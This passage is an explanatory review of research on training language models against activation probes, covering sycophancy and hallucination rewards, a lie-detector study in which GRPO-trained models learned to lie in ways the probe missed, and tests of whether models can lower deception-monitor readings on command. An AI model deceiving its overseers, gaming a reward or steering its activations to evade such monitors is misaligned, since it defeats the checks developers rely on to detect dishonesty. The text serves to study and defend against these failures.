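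They also tried a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, on 100 poems. Its original reward already lowered sycophancy, contrary to what they had expected, and the penalty lowered it further.

GPT-4 saw only the comments, so these results don't depend on the probe's readings. But they are early, and the test was fairly easy because one of the probe's four training sets consisted of comments on other poems. The researchers also didn't train a model on the new reward, so no model could have learned what the probe misses.

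### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A team at the company Goodfire did train a model on probe readings. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Two probes find claims in an answer and estimate whether each one is false. When a claim looks false, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, are the reward. (All four pool hidden states with attention, so they are not the simple linear probes of the earlier formula.)

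During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. If the probes read the trained model's own activations, changes to its weights could alter the readings directly, much as editing a hidden state does.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each correction, the system generated 32 attempts, decided by majority vote whether to retract or correct, and then used the probe scores to pick the best attempt. The 58% reduction combines three effects.

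| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections fix or withdraw false claims already made | 13 |

Only the first figure measures how training changed the model's ordinary answers. When the researchers did not insert the corrections into the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring when its corrections were inserted. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from using probes to interrupt the model while it writes.

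The probes' scores nevertheless remained useful for selecting attempts. When the researchers used them to choose from up to 256 of the untrained model's attempts, the share of successful corrections was still rising at 256, with no sign of the reversal that probe B shows in the table above. The scores also ranked the attempts just as well when computed from the trained model as from the frozen copy.

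These checks are only partly independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results. Its verdicts don't depend on the probe readings, but they share any mistakes it made in the labels. If Gemini labels a certain kind of vague retraction as acceptable, the probes learn to score it that way, the model learns to write it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, but that audit was not independent of the study.

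They also checked for obvious ways of gaming the reward. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not become more accurate by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. On ten standard benchmarks of general ability, which don't involve Gemini's judgement, nine scores changed by no more than one point and the MMLU score fell by two.

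The researchers conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but that this might change with more training.

### Preference learning with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found conditions under which evasion is easier. They built 65,000 examples, each of which gives a model some facts and a question about them and has one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about recent problems, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the assistant's notes.

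The study simulates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer the deceptive answer if they don't notice the deception, and expensive reviewers always notice it. A linear probe decides which answers the expensive reviewers see. An undetected lie is then worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, an undetected lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons, and a detected one in 12%. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

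The probe here only raises an alarm, and a more reliable check decides what happens next. The probe still becomes a target because the developer trains the model on the resulting labels. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the probe's results out of the training data, even if the probe only raises alarms while the model runs.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels with two methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and generates none of its own during training.

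| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the lying rate rose abruptly to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70–75%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

Average rewards don't explain the abrupt rise. If the probe catches a share p of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. At a detection rate of 65% that is 0.05, far below the reward of 1 for telling the truth, so a model that lied indiscriminately would do badly. The GRPO models must have learned which lies the probe misses, and they did evade it almost every time. Training again selected large discrepancies, this time in a model that can look for them. DPO gives a model much less opportunity to search,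 which probably explains most of the difference between the two methods.

The third factor was the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In theory, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that 0.1% of the reference model's answers are undetected lies, the rest are truthful, and each lie earns a reward 1 higher than a truthful answer. Training with β = 1 raises the share of lies to only 0.3%, but β = 0.2 raises it to 13% and β = 0.1 to 96%. The harm from a small flaw in the probe can therefore depend heavily on how far the developer lets the model drift from the reference model.

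The experiment had the same pattern, although its values of β are not comparable with these. With GRPO and a detection rate of about 70%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β rose. At a detection rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. With DPO, β made no significant difference.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, training methods that involve little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. Higher detection rates require more reviews, but the extra work seems small. Moving from about 70% to about 90% detection raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%.

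The exact limits probably won't carry over to other settings. The study used one dataset, a fixed formula in place of human reviewers, and a starting model already trained to be honest. It also tested the models on the same kind of conversation it trained them on. A reward model with access to the true rewards generally led to more lying, so better reward models may require better probes.

This probe also read the original model's hidden states, so freezing the probe can't fully explain Prasad and colleagues' better result. The incentives may explain more, because nothing in their reward favoured false claims, whereas here an undetected lie earned a higher reward than the truth. A sycophancy penalty is closer to the second case whenever the rest of the reward favours flattery, as it did with UltraRM.

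### Whether a model can shift its own readings

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that, according to earlier work, some models and inputs lower a probe's reading while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. To study whether an ordinary model can change its own readings on request, without any training to do so, researchers borrow the method of neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal from their own brain activity and learn to change it.

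An earlier study reported that models could control their hidden states, but it told them to write new sentences to match a label. A model can do that by choosing suitable words, such as kind ones for a morality probe. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by having four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 and had to raise it, without knowing that the score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. In some runs the researchers reversed the score, so a model in control of its hidden states should have moved the probe's reading the other way.

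Readings tended to rise over the conversation whichever score the model saw, even a random one. The researchers compared the normal and reversed scores in 120 settings, half of which tested probe readings and half the model's own description of the sentence. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 settings, 24 of which involved sentiment, but the effects were all small.

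Baldelli and colleagues tested ten models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, using 42 measurements of their hidden states. When the models could write freely, they moved their own measurements by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other models of similar skill moved those measurements about as much by writing sentences for them, so the effect came at least partly from the choice of words. When the sentence was fixed, seven models had no control over their measurements. For the other three, the measurements differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points between instructions to raise them and instructions to lower them.

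The researchers then used six monitors for safety-related concepts such as deception, along with sentences that those monitors flag. Averaged over the monitors, none of the eight models tested could lower the score when instructed to. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, could raise it slightly, but only when it wasn't told what the score measured. Letting the models reason before each sentence didn't give them lasting control.

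So these models pose little threat to a monitor in this way, though larger ones might pose more. Training is a more serious concern because it doesn't require the model to control anything. The model only has to produce some outputs that the probe scores too favourably, and the reward will reinforce them.

The monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A fixed threshold could therefore classify the same sentence differently early and late in a conversation, even if the model was not trying to evade detection.

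### Safeguards

Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model prevents training from changing the score by altering the activations the probe reads, but it requires one extra pass through the copy. The probe still makes the same errors about text. If a sycophancy probe partly responds to warmth, a model can still earn reward by becoming colder.

A held-out probe, trained separately and never used in the reward, can reveal some of these errors. Suppose training lowers the reward probe's sycophancy reading by 1.0, of which 0.4 is a real reduction and 0.6 is discrepancy. If the held-out probe shares half of that discrepancy, its reading falls by 0.7. The gap between 1.0 and 0.7 is a warning, but a developer who relied on the held-out probe would still overestimate the real reduction of 0.4. Training the held-out probe on different data, with a different labeller, should reduce the discrepancy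 the two probes share. A held-out probe also becomes a target if the developer uses it to choose between training runs, since picking the best of 20 runs is the same kind of selection as picking the best of 20 answers.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, almost all of the deceptive GRPO model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught these answers but also raised more false alarms. A developer should therefore track how the whole distribution of scores changes during training, as well as the share above the threshold.

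Limits on drift helped in that experiment, but they also hold back the change the developer wants. If the original model flatters its users, staying close to it preserves some of the flattery. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that when the errors in a reward have a heavy tail, a model can earn a very high reward while doing poorly on the true goal, even while staying close to the original. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such strong penalties on drift are practical for the largest models, whose developers tend to use weaker ones.

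Retraining the probe on the new model's outputs can correct errors that training has exposed. This requires new labels from a judge that the model hasn't learned to satisfy, and further training may expose errors in the new probe. The experiments described here kept their probes fixed, so they don't show whether repeated retraining would lead to good behaviour or only to errors that are harder to find.

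All these safeguards depend on someone eventually checking the behaviour. If 2% of answers exploit the probe, a reader of 150 random answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Reading the answers with the highest rewards is more efficient, because selecting for high reward also selects for answers that the probe misjudges.

### What would show that a probe has survived

The most direct test would be to track both the probe reading and an independent score for the behaviour while optimising the reading more strongly. The developer can select from more answers, train for longer or weaken the KL penalty until the reading improves without an improvement in the behaviour. If that never happens in testing, the probe may still fail under stronger optimisation, but the developer knows how much it has been tested against. A second training run with the probe's term removed from the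 reward would show how much of the improvement is due to the probe.

The developer also needs fresh labels for the trained model's outputs, to measure the probe's detection rate and false-positive rate at the old threshold. The probe may work less well even if the model behaves better. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are sycophantic before training, and the probe catches 90 of them. After training, 40 are sycophantic and the probe catches only 4. Sycophancy has fallen by more than half, but the number of sycophantic answers the probe misses has risen from 10 to 36. A developer using the probe as an alarm would need a new one before releasing the model.
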